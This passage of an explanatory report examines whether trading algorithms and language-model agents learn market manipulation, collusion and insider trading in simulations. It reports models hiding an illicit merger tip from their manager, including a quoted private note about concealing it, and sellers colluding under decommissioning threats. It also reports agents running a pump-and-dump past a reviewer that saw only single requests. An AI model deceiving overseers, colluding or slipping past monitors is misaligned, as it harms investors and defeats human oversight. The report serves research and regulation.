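Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, then added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation again reduced the manipulator's earnings in the market and significantly increased its earnings from the benchmark. People on the other side of the benchmark contracts bore the cost, although they might never have traded the underlying asset. In the earlier study, the ordinary traders gained as a group because the manipulator gave them unusually good prices.

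The learning program traded at bad prices without being told to. But the researchers included the benchmark holding in its reward and made that holding four times as large as the biggest position the program could take in the market. Each extra point on the average price added 40 to the reward, so raising the average was an obvious way to increase it. The experiment is therefore less surprising than one in which a program finds a pump-and-dump from single trades, but it more closely resembles real cases such as Athena's and DRW's.

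The result suggests basing a program's reward only on its own trades, so that it gains nothing from moving a benchmark that affects the firm's other contracts. This precaution fails if managers choose between versions of the program by the firm's total profit, because their choice then also rewards gains on those contracts.

### Two informed traders who hold back

Dou and colleagues studied a strategy in which the programs make money by moving prices less than they otherwise would. Their market is based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model of how informed traders' orders affect prices. In each period, a new asset trades and then pays out its true value, which averages 1.

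Two informed traders know the asset's value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors, whom Dou and colleagues call "information-insensitive", buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, without trying to find out the true value. A market maker sets the price. It sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders, but not who sent them.

Suppose the true value is 2. With the paper's main settings, each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. The table ignores noise, and 171 units is the most either trader could buy in the experiment.

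| Informed traders' purchases | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both act as a cartel and buy 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One buys 171, the other 125 | 1.59 | 69.8 and 51.0 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by buying heavily while the other holds back. The cartel price is also further from the true value of 2, so everyone else learns less from it.

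Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with two programs that used Q-learning, the method Byrd had used for spoofing. Each program knew the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period, and chose one of 15 order sizes. It couldn't communicate with the other program or see its orders. In each experiment, 1,000 separate pairs of programs learned to trade. Across a wide range of settings, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competitive profits, for one of two reasons.

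### Punishment through prices

When there is little noise, a trader can tell from the last price whether the other held back. At the lower of the paper's two main noise levels, random orders typically move the price by only 0.0002, so a price of 1.59 instead of 1.50 is a clear sign that somebody bought more than the cartel amount.

The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price and trade heavily after a strong one. In the example, a program that traded heavily while the others held back would gain 7.3 immediately, then lose about 6.9 in each period of competition that followed. With the paper's discount of 5% per period, two such periods would be enough to make deviating unprofitable on average.

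Neither program needs to understand punishment to learn this pattern. Early in training, both act mostly at random, and large orders look profitable. As random choices become rarer, both trade heavily, and the estimated value of heavy trading falls. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that smaller orders earn more after a moderate price, while large ones remain better after a strong price. Once both programs trade less after moderate prices, more moderate prices follow, which reinforces the pattern.

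### Too cautious after bad luck

At the higher noise level, random orders typically move the price by 0.2, which obscures the signal. The programs still hold back, but now because of an error in learning.

Suppose the value is again 2 and the noise traders buy 200 units, which raises the price by 0.4. If both programs buy 167 units, each loses about 11. If both buy 125, each still makes 12.5. After a run of such bad luck, a program gives the larger order a low estimated value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, the estimate is too high, but the program keeps using the order and further experience corrects the estimate.

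Noise affects large orders more, so this imbalance eliminates more of them. Dou and colleagues call the result "artificial stupidity" and the use of punishment "artificial intelligence". The mistake is profitable only because the other program makes it too.

The two mechanisms respond differently to market conditions, which helps tell them apart. The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, dated March 2025.

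| | Punishment | Excessive caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing the future more | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

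Punishment also needs many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker concentrates on working out the true value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so prices reveal too little about whether one of them has stopped cooperating.

### Is this collusion, and is it forbidden?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. They avoid the contradiction by defining collusion by its results. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain briefly at the others' expense by deviating from the shared strategy.

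Their definition is useful for economics, but it doesn't make the conduct illegal. They acknowledge that American antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so it would largely miss what these programs do. Brown's objection is most persuasive for the cautious programs, which have only made similar mistakes. Programs that respond to a rival's heavy trading by trading heavily themselves are closer to an ordinary cartel, even without an agreement.

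Another doubt is that the programs could choose only orders ranging from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive one, or about 121 to 171 units in the example. Almost any error therefore led to less trading than under competition. By the model's formulas, two programs picking at random from the 15 permitted sizes would earn about 60.3 each on average, two-thirds of the way from competitive to cartel profits.

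High profits alone are therefore weak evidence that the programs learned to collude. The evidence for punishment is better, because random choices would not produce heavy trading specifically after a strong price. The best evidence for excessive caution is that collusion fell when Dou and colleagues reduced the noise. Allowing much larger orders would be a harder test, because programs could then err by trading too much as well as too little.

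### Could real programs learn this?

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. If each period lasted one second of an ordinary American trading day, that would take about three to 8,500 years; at one period per millisecond, it would take six hours to eight and a half years. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, described its question as how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilized. Real markets may change long before the algorithms reach that point.

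Firms could avoid the delay by training in simulation, where a full experiment took Dou and colleagues at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But the programs in those experiments learned by adapting to each other, while rival firms would normally train theirs separately, against their own guesses about competitors. The prices that trigger punishment might differ between two programs trained separately, so this kind of collusion could break down once they traded in the same market. Excessive caution seems more likely to survive, because each program can develop it from its own bad luck.

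Separate firms might also use different algorithms. In the March version, all the programs were identical, which Dou and colleagues describe as helpful but not necessary for collusion. The July version also tests programs that learn at different speeds. According to Aldridge, programs trained on similar data or built on the same model may share their errors, which is a reason to expect some similarity in practice.

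Dou and colleagues go further in the March version and argue that firms would choose to keep using similar, basic algorithms, because if one upgraded, the others would too, and all of them would make little profit. This is hard to believe of an industry in which firms have competed for advantages of a few nanoseconds on Eurex. A firm that found its rivals trading too cautiously could make money by trading more and would have little reason to wait for them to catch up.

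## Do language-model traders keep to rules they already know?

The learning programs in the simulations described so far had no information about market-abuse law. Large language models, however, learn from text that includes statutes, court judgments and news about insider trading. Even if a firm leaves the law out of the prompt, the instructions it gives the model, ignorance of the law no longer explains a breach.

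### Insider trading, alone and in teams

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, had seven language models each manage a simulated company's investments. All seven were versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek that anyone can download, well behind today's best models. Each model received a public recommendation to hold its shares and a private tip about a coming merger. It decided whether to trade, reported its reasons to a manager, and was then asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

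In another version, one copy of a model gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third trades and writes the report. None of the prompts includes an instruction to use the tip or to hide it.

| Share of all runs | One model | One model after honesty training | Team | Team after honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 24% | 68% | 37% |
| Also hid the tip in the report | 32% | 19% | 62% | 32% |
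| Also kept hiding it when asked | 31% | 16% | 62% | 30% |

Models that traded on the tip nearly always hid that they had. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private notes that it needed an answer "without revealing that I acted on improper information". It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the shares' potential. The model itself had called the information improper, so it knew the rule.

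The honesty training supports the same conclusion. It used general examples of admitting to dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of them about insider trading. The models traded on the tip less often even though the training taught them no securities law. In a further stage, using a small honesty-trained model to guide the training of larger ones cut the figures in the last row to 6% for single models and 15% for teams.

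Instructions to act ethically worked much better on single models than on teams. Under the harshest pressure, a threat to the organization itself, teams with these instructions still traded on the tip and kept hiding it in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single models.

Part of the difference may come from the wording of the job descriptions rather than from teamwork. The first team member's role was to pass on relevant "public and private market signals", which makes sharing the tip part of the job. The last member then receives the tip along with a colleague's recommendation. Giving a single model the same job description would show how much the wording matters.

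### The original test

The scenario comes from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the set-up. GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated investment manager at a fictional firm that badly needed a better quarter. A colleague sent Alpha a confidential merger tip that management would not have wanted it to use. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided telling its manager about the tip. How often it traded this way depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged such trades.

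A Bank of Italy researcher initially failed to get a model to make the forbidden trade, and the researcher's team reproduced the result only about a year later. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, the team's study by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, tested whether models would ignore basic financial ethics and regulation, but did not test for deception. OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to have stronger guardrails than the other models.

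Leading models may have improved since. In March 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported low rates of covert deception and sabotage in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, similar to those in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those assessments covered deception in general, so they are only indirect evidence about insider trading. Even a low rate on the original test would be hard to interpret now, because the scenario has been public since 2023 and may be in newer models' training data.

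### Ordinary trading tasks

The insider-trading test deliberately tempts the model. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave current models the plainer task of trading one asset for ten simulated days, starting with $100,000 and making three decisions a day. The prompt stated the rules, which in the version based on Chinese shares barred the trader from selling short, reselling shares on the day it bought them, or trading when the price was more than 10% from the previous close. A program checked every order and rejected any that broke a rule or that the trader couldn't cover.

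| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that broke a trading rule | 8.0% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| All rejected orders, cautious persona | 3.2% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| All rejected orders, aggressive persona | 14.6% | 13.7% | 28.8% |
| Sessions without any orders | 42.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% |

The first row averages over five sets of rules, but only the Chinese set and an artificial strict set contained rules that count towards the rate. Under those two sets alone, the rate is about 20% for Astra and nearly 30% for Fable and Kimi. Astra's rate is lower partly because it sometimes placed no orders, and a session without orders counts as a session without breaches.

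Some of these breaches are weak evidence about whether the models respect rules. The prompt didn't show how many shares the trader had bought that day, which the trader needed to know before reselling. Luo and colleagues also made the price jump by 15% on two of the days. Once the price was outside the permitted band, every order broke the rule, so the trader could comply only by waiting. But giving the models complete information hardly changed the rejection rates for Astra and Fable.

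DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier model, wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but still tried to sell 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

This looks more like carelessness than scheming. Instructions to make money while avoiding detection had no consistent effect on rejections, but an aggressive persona or an instruction to maximize profit was associated with more. The comparisons used different price paths, so they can't prove that the instructions caused the difference.

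*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for manipulation in 1,680 short sessions in a simulated order book, where Claude Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 either bought 40 lots cheaply or made a market. In many sessions, an imbalance between buy and sell orders moved prices, so a spoofer could have influenced them. Neither model triggered any alerts for spoofing-like patterns, and the only alerts were for self-trades.

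When nothing blocked self-trades, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct in the prompt, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder mainly made it trade less. The self-trades look like accidental side effects, not wash trades, and Sonnet's improvement suggests that it could avoid most of them when reminded about conduct.

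Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet directly to design a spoofing schedule that would escape detection. It refused in all 240 rounds, but they tried only one wording.

These results are reassuring about the two models' default behavior. But each session included only 12 decisions, and nothing carried over from one session to the next. Byrd's earlier Q-learning program learned to spoof because it kept adjusting its behavior in response to its profits. A language model that a firm trained on trading profits for months might behave differently from one that was only prompted.

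### Does the scenario supply the motive?

One objection to the insider-trading test is that the researchers wrote most of the story, including the worried managers, the bad quarter and the tip, and the model continued a familiar plot. Shkolnikov compares the model to someone who is handed a misleading script and reads it aloud, which may deceive a listener even though the reader didn't come up with the deception.

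Shkolnikov tested this with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, by placing a completed trade in the conversation and asking whether non-public information had reached Alpha beforehand. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no" rather than having it generate an answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a single false answer may have had a low probability.

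The models' answers depended on whether a lie could work. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. A model following a fixed script would have answered the same way whether or not the manager knew. But the effect also depended on the wording of the question. In Gemma, it was 59 points with positively worded questions and only 8 with negatively worded ones. In Qwen, it was 25 points with positive wording and 1 with negative.

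Other results support the objection. Telling the models to maximize returns made them more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealment would have lost them the gains. That looks more like playing a greedy trader than calculating a profit, although the models sometimes got the payoffs wrong, which weakens the comparison. Explicitly suggesting a cover story also increased concealment much more than a motive alone did, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

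These controls concern only the lie, since Shkolnikov had already written the trade into the conversation. They make it hard to claim that the models had deceptive goals of their own. That matters less to a firm deciding whether to let a model trade, because the firm would also give it a role, a profit target and bad news about the quarter. If those are enough to make the model ignore the law, it doesn't help the firm that the motive came from the prompt. The objection is stronger against using such tests to estimate how often models would break the law in practice, since they would rarely face such a strong temptation in real trading.

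The four origins used to classify real cases fit these violations poorly. Nobody specified the insider trade, and no training rewarded the models for profits in this market. The closest label is a learned violation, because the model worked out the actions itself to reach a goal. But its written notes, unlike a trading network's weights, may show that it identified the information as improper. A firm that kept such notes and never read them would find it harder to deny recklessness.

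### A trading program that controls a language model

In Byrd's 2025 experiment, by contrast, a reinforcement-learning program traded shares and also set a sentiment value between −1 and 1. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned that value into a social media post. When the value for Apple was very high, for example, the language model wrote that a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" was coming.

A simple program, the follower, read a sample of the recent posts about once a minute, classified their mood, and traded in the same direction. Both programs traded against a replay of real Nasdaq orders in nine securities over five days. The learning program's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio, and it was given no description of what the sentiment number did.

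Byrd ran 180 trials with the posts and 180 without. These are the average results per trial:

| | Learning program | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Without posts | $533 | −$17 |
| With posts | $803 | −$20 |

The learning program's profits rose by 50% on average, with increases in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to manipulate the follower. But the follower's losses grew by only about $2.50, or 14%, while the learning program gained $270. Nearly all the extra money must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react to the new prices.

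The gain may also be partly luck. Results varied so much between trials that, if the trials were independent, a difference of $270 or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. Comparing results for the same security on the same day would be more precise, but Byrd reports only the separate averages. Byrd also does not count how often the program praised shares it owned and criticized shares it had sold short, which would be the most direct evidence of a pump-and-dump. A useful control would be to let the program post but have the follower ignore its posts.

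All the results come from the periods the program trained on. The follower also never learned to rely less on the feed, and one that adapted might soon ignore it.

Even so, the design shows how knowledge of a rule can become irrelevant. Llama's training data presumably included material about pump-and-dump schemes, but its prompt only asked an "opinionated stock analyst" for a post in a certain mood, and it had no access to the trading program's holdings. The trading program had that data but wasn't trained on any text, so neither part of the system had everything it needed to recognize the violation.

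### Sellers who can talk to each other

Language models can discuss prices, unlike the Q-learning traders of Dou and colleagues, which held back without communicating. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues set up a market with five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. Everyone could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The competitive price was $90. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 played every role.

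| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but buyers rejected most of their offers. As a result, the five sellers together earned less than a third of the $1,500 they would have earned if each had sold one lot at $90 in every round.

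Prices fell when the overseer read the sellers' messages and the prompt warned that colluding sellers would lose their licences. But a message from the CEO threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, and it completely outweighed the overseer's effect when both were present. The CEO's message also said management would score sellers by the average price of their completed trades. One sale at $97 scores higher than 30 sales at $92, so the models were partly doing what the prompt rewarded.

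The choice of model made less difference. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, but the margins of error overlap. The Claude sellers compromised more readily with buyers.

### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

Some of Dou and colleagues' traders earned high profits without punishing anyone who deviated. To test whether language models punish price cuts, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Both markets used the same random numbers, so they should have differed only because of the cut. A rival's response is 1 if it matches the cut, for example by charging 1.63 when it would have charged 1.81, and 0 if it ignores the cut.

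Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each rival, with profit measured on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly).

| Rival during training | Profit | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 |
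| A seller that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A seller that undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The last two models earned the same profits, but only the one trained against an undercutting rival defended them. The other had learned only not to cut prices, so a newcomer could undercut it freely. The defence appeared in only four of nine training runs, and it made large price cuts by a rival unprofitable but not small ones.

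Tran and Yu also trained models in the kind of trading market that Dou and colleagues used. In one case, two copies of Qwen earned 15% more than competitive profits, slightly more than a perfect cartel would earn on average. But neither copy reacted when the other traded more aggressively, and the model traded the same way when it had no rival. It had learned to order exactly as many units as the value in its prompt, a rule that happened to suit that market.

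Of the nine models that received only a prompt, one punished price cuts in the pricing market, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. This weakens the evidence from Agrawal and colleagues, who judged coordination largely from the sellers' written reasoning. Antitrust enforcers could still be interested in the sellers' messages, whether or not the plan in them worked.

### A manipulation made of ordinary requests

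A trader can follow every rule it checks and still take part in a manipulation if each check covers only one order. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. They prompted one agent, the "whale", to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. They prompted the promoter to buy early, stir up enthusiasm and sell before the others, and three retail agents to trust confident posts and follow trends.

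The scheme was therefore designed, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent it, although the agents chose their own words, orders and timing. Haiku's participation contrasts with Sonnet's refusal to write a spoofing schedule, but the models and the requests differed.

In half of the eight runs, another language model reviewed each financial request before it reached the exchange and could allow, flag or block it. Launching a token, buying it and selling it are all ordinary requests. In the run that Li and colleagues reconstructed in detail, agents coordinated privately while promoting a token called MOON in public, and a follower took a position. The reviewer repeatedly blocked attempts to sell. It did not block a later request, and the creator's token balance changed in the same cycle. The records can't prove that this request caused the change, because several agents acted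 before the exchange saved the balances.

The reviewer had little chance of seeing the whole scheme because it received only the agent's request, a limited memory and up to five recent messages written by that agent. It didn't receive the agent's role, the agent's inbox or what the other agents had written. Li and colleagues didn't test a reviewer that could read everything.

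## Has a learned violation been found in a live market?

All the learned violations described so far happened in simulated markets. As of early December 2026, no published judgment, settlement or regulator's statement appears to identify one in a live market. Regulators have warned that learning programs could manipulate prices. Some lawyers have written as if this had already happened, but one misdescribed a court ruling and another relied on a simulation.

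### What regulators have reported

The Dutch regulator, the AFM, came closest to looking for such a case. After its 2022 investigation of high-frequency firms, it published a table of risks and noted which ones it had encountered. It had found models that were hard to explain or that other traders might be able to manipulate. It had not found an algorithm that had learned to manipulate or collude, because none of the firms used reinforcement learning. But the AFM relied on surveys and interviews about how the algorithms worked internally and did not study how they interacted with other traders, so its findings don't show whether anyone had searched the firms' orders for manipulation.

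In April 2026 the AFM described how a self-learning algorithm might discover spoofing, but gave no example from a live market. To illustrate how a program can exploit its objective, the AFM used a boat-racing game in which the program drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank is studying such agents in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements.

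In computer security, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human instruction. Lacking a market example, Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk uses this one in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* to ask how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and what could replace proof of a guilty mind if no person was behind it.

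Regulators are still charging people with spoofing. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) filed settled charges against Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader, alleging that he made more than $1.3 million by spoofing over 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, which let Americans trade foreign companies' shares.

### Two claims that a learned violation has occurred

In March 2026 a law firm's article, *The Legal Fallout Of AI-Driven Market Manipulation* (Haeberle, 2026), described *USA v. Heppner* as a landmark ruling on manipulation by AI. According to the article, prosecutors accused the defendants of using trading bots for wash trading or spoofing in digital assets. The defence supposedly argued that the algorithms acted autonomously, and the court refused to dismiss the charges.

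The court's memorandum, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), is about whether prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million through false statements and undisclosed transactions that benefited him. AI comes into the ruling only because Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his defence after learning that he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them because the rules protecting communications with lawyers and preparations for trial did not apply. The memorandum doesn't mention trading bots, spoofing or wash trading, and Rakoff was not deciding whether to dismiss the charges.

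Even if Haeberle's account were accurate, it would describe a designed violation, not a learned one, because in it the defendants use their algorithms to create a false impression of market activity.

The other claim exaggerates real research. In a legal commentary, Fishman (2025) writes that AI systems "are learning to manipulate markets autonomously". The evidence given is a study in which algorithms arrived at manipulation as an "optimal investment strategy". That phrase, and the description of programmers who did not intend manipulation, match Mizuta's pump-and-dump experiment, in which no real investor traded.

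### How much live trading is learned?

Finding no learned violations means little if hardly any learning programs are trading. Firms in the AFM's 2022 sample mostly used machine learning to predict prices, and fixed rules placed the orders. In options trading, firms also used machine learning to estimate quantities such as volatility. They regularly updated the models' weights, so a program's behaviour could change even though its possible actions stayed the same.

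Newer surveys cover more firms but ask broader questions. In April 2026 the AFM reported on 323 Dutch institutions, including fund managers, proprietary traders and trading platforms. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports that 53% of them used AI or intended to within a year, with proprietary traders and larger fund managers leading. A firm that only uses a chatbot to summarize documents could presumably count towards that figure.

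In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey that separated AI agents by how much they could do alone. Business Quarter gives these results:

| What the firm's agents could do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. The survey covered financial services generally, so an agent with conditional autonomy might be handling payments or complaints rather than trading. The AFM said in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and usually remained subject to approvals designed by people.

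None of these figures shows what share of orders comes from programs that learned their own actions. That share is probably small, but it isn't zero, because at least one large bank has described such a program in detail.

### RBC's Aiden

RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, launched its Aiden platform in 2020, according to RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival*. Aiden uses a learned policy to execute clients' orders, so such policies were already trading in live markets when the AFM found none in its Dutch sample.

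*Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, by the bank's AI laboratory, RBC Borealis, explains how the program works. At each step, a neural network receives several hundred measurements of the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and of what Aiden has done so far and how much it still has to trade. The network then chooses a level of aggressiveness, ranging from trading immediately at the best available price to doing nothing or removing its existing orders. A separate system turns this choice into limit orders.

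This design leaves Aiden much less freedom than Byrd's program had. If a client wants to buy, none of the choices RBC Borealis describes would let Aiden place a sell order, so it could not carry out the usual spoof, which needs orders on both sides.

The reward leaves a different opening. It depends on the gap between Aiden's own prices and the market's volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, over the whole period. For a buyer, this amounts to

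reward per share = market VWAP − average price paid

A buyer can raise this reward by paying less or by making everyone else pay more. Suppose a program has to buy 1,000 shares. It buys 900 at $10.00, then buys the rest so aggressively that the price rises to $10.10 and stays there.

| | Program buys | Others trade |
|---|---|---|
| At $10.00 | 900 shares | 4,000 shares |
| At $10.10 | 100 shares | 5,000 shares |

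The program pays $10.01 per share on average, while the market's average is $10.051. It beats the benchmark by 4.1 cents per share, even though its client pays a cent more per share than if the price had stayed at $10.00. The example is extreme, because buying 100 shares would rarely move a price by 1% for the rest of the day, and nothing published suggests that Aiden has learned to do this. But the restriction on Aiden's actions wouldn't rule out this strategy, which requires only buying at different speeds.

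RBC's second program, Aiden Arrival, doesn't have this particular incentive if, as its name suggests, its reward is measured against the price when the client's order arrives, which later trades can't change. In the example, the program would score −1 cent per share for pushing the price up.

Aiden's training also affects what it can learn. RBC Borealis trains it in a simulated market based on historical data, and says that several learning programs can compete there and learn from one another. A simulation that only replayed old prices would not show the profit from manipulation, as Mizuta's backtest did not, but programs that compete with one another could learn at least something about how others react to their orders.

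The DESK's *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* describes the newer program as learning "in real-time" within guardrails. This could mean that live trading changes the network's weights, which would make real traders' reactions part of its training, or only that the network keeps a memory of the current order and adjusts to events, as the original Aiden does. Changing the weights during live trading would give the program far more opportunity to discover manipulation after its release.

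RBC has also planned to use the technology for currencies and interest-rate products, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. RBC has a reason to publicize Aiden because it wants clients to use it. Firms that trade only their own money have no such reason, so they may be using learned programs that no outsider knows about.

### Why violations could be missing from the record

Even if a program had learned to break a rule, several things would keep the case out of public view, including the delay before regulators file. The SEC says Wang's spoofing began in October 2021 and continued until at least November 2024, and it filed its case in June 2026. If a program learned to spoof in 2025 and regulators took as long, the case would not become public until about 2030.

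Charges that require proof of intent are also easier to bring against designed violations. Coscia's prosecutors had a programmer who remembered the word "decoy", and the SEC had Athena's emails. A learned violation might leave no such evidence, so American prosecutors choosing between two suspicious patterns have reason to pursue the one with incriminating messages. European authorities can act on the effect of misleading orders without proving intent or establishing where the pattern came from, so they could already have penalized a learned violation without recognizing it as one.

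Settlements make this more likely. A settlement has to describe the conduct and the rule it broke, but if a firm agrees to pay for misleading orders, neither side has to explain in public whether a programmer, a parameter search or a learning algorithm chose them.

Regulators also rarely seem to receive the training records they would need to classify a case. European firms assess their own trading systems every year, and the AFM announced that it would request the resulting validation reports from some firms in the third quarter of 2026. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, European regulators should check how these assessments deal with AI, and firms should watch for small untested changes that add up to a large one. The reports can show whether a firm has thought about the risk, but they can't replace training records.

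The AFM has called on firms to document each version of a model, its retraining, any changes to its objective and any human interventions. Without such records, even the firm might not know when a behaviour began. The AFM also points out that a self-learning program's behaviour can drift while its code stays the same. A complex program may also vary its timing or spread its orders across exchanges, which the AFM notes makes a pattern harder to see.

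### Could caution explain the empty record?

The record may also be empty because firms have been careful. The Dutch firms knew the danger of reinforcement learning and were not using it. RBC let Aiden choose only how aggressively to trade. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Her statement was not about manipulation, but it fits the view that few programs have had the chance to learn it.

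Regulators also find violations that nobody intended, as FINRA did when it asked about Latour's orders. A firm accused of spoofing under American law would have a strong reason to reveal that its program had learned the pattern, because that might defeat the charge of intent. If such cases were common, some defendant would probably have tried this argument in open court by now.

These are good reasons to doubt that learned violations are widespread, but weaker evidence that none has happened. Latour's orders broke a rule that investigators could check against displayed prices, whereas spoofing often looks like ordinary cancellation. A firm might also settle quietly to avoid telling its clients and other regulators that it had lost control of a program.

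Breeden expects the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms use more advanced AI. If no learned violation has been found because cautious firms gave their programs few choices, cases may appear once firms give the programs more.

### How much should an empty record change anyone's mind?

A small calculation can show how much depends on the chance of detection. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one learned violation has occurred in a live market. Let d be the probability that such a violation would by now have led to a public case that identified it as learned. Assume for the moment that there was at most one violation, and that no court or regulator would label a case as learned by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

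probability after finding no case = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. Out of 1,000 equally likely histories, 500 contain a violation. If d is 5%, a public case appears in 25 of those. Since there is no public case, those 25 are ruled out, leaving 475 with a violation and 500 without. The probability of a violation falls only from 50% to 48.7%. If d is 50%, 250 histories with a violation remain, and the probability falls to 33.3%.

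| Belief before looking | After an empty record, d = 5% | After an empty record, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

If a learned violation has a 5% chance of being detected, the lack of detected cases should barely change anyone's estimate of whether one has occurred. Even if the chance is 50%, someone who was initially 80% confident that one had occurred should still think it more likely than not.

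Nobody knows the real value of d, but it could be as low as 5% even if regulators are competent. Suppose they have a 40% chance of noticing the orders, then a 50% chance of completing each of three further steps: investigating the firm's internal records, finding enough there to show that the program learned the behaviour, and publishing that conclusion. The overall chance is then 5%. For it to reach 50%, each of the four steps would need to succeed about 84% of the time. Given the delays and the missing training records, 5% seems more realistic for now.

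The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against many learned violations than against one. If there were 50, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming a public case, the chance that all would stay hidden is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Someone who initially considered 50 violations and none equally likely should therefore lower the probability of 50 from 50% to about 7%. If the comparison were between ten violations and none, the probability of ten should fall to about 37%.

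These figures make the generous assumption that regulators detect or miss each learned violation independently. If regulators miss one because they never see training records, they will probably miss the others for the same reason. The lack of known cases should then lower belief that learned violations occur by less than the figures suggest.

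## What can stop an order before it reaches the exchange?

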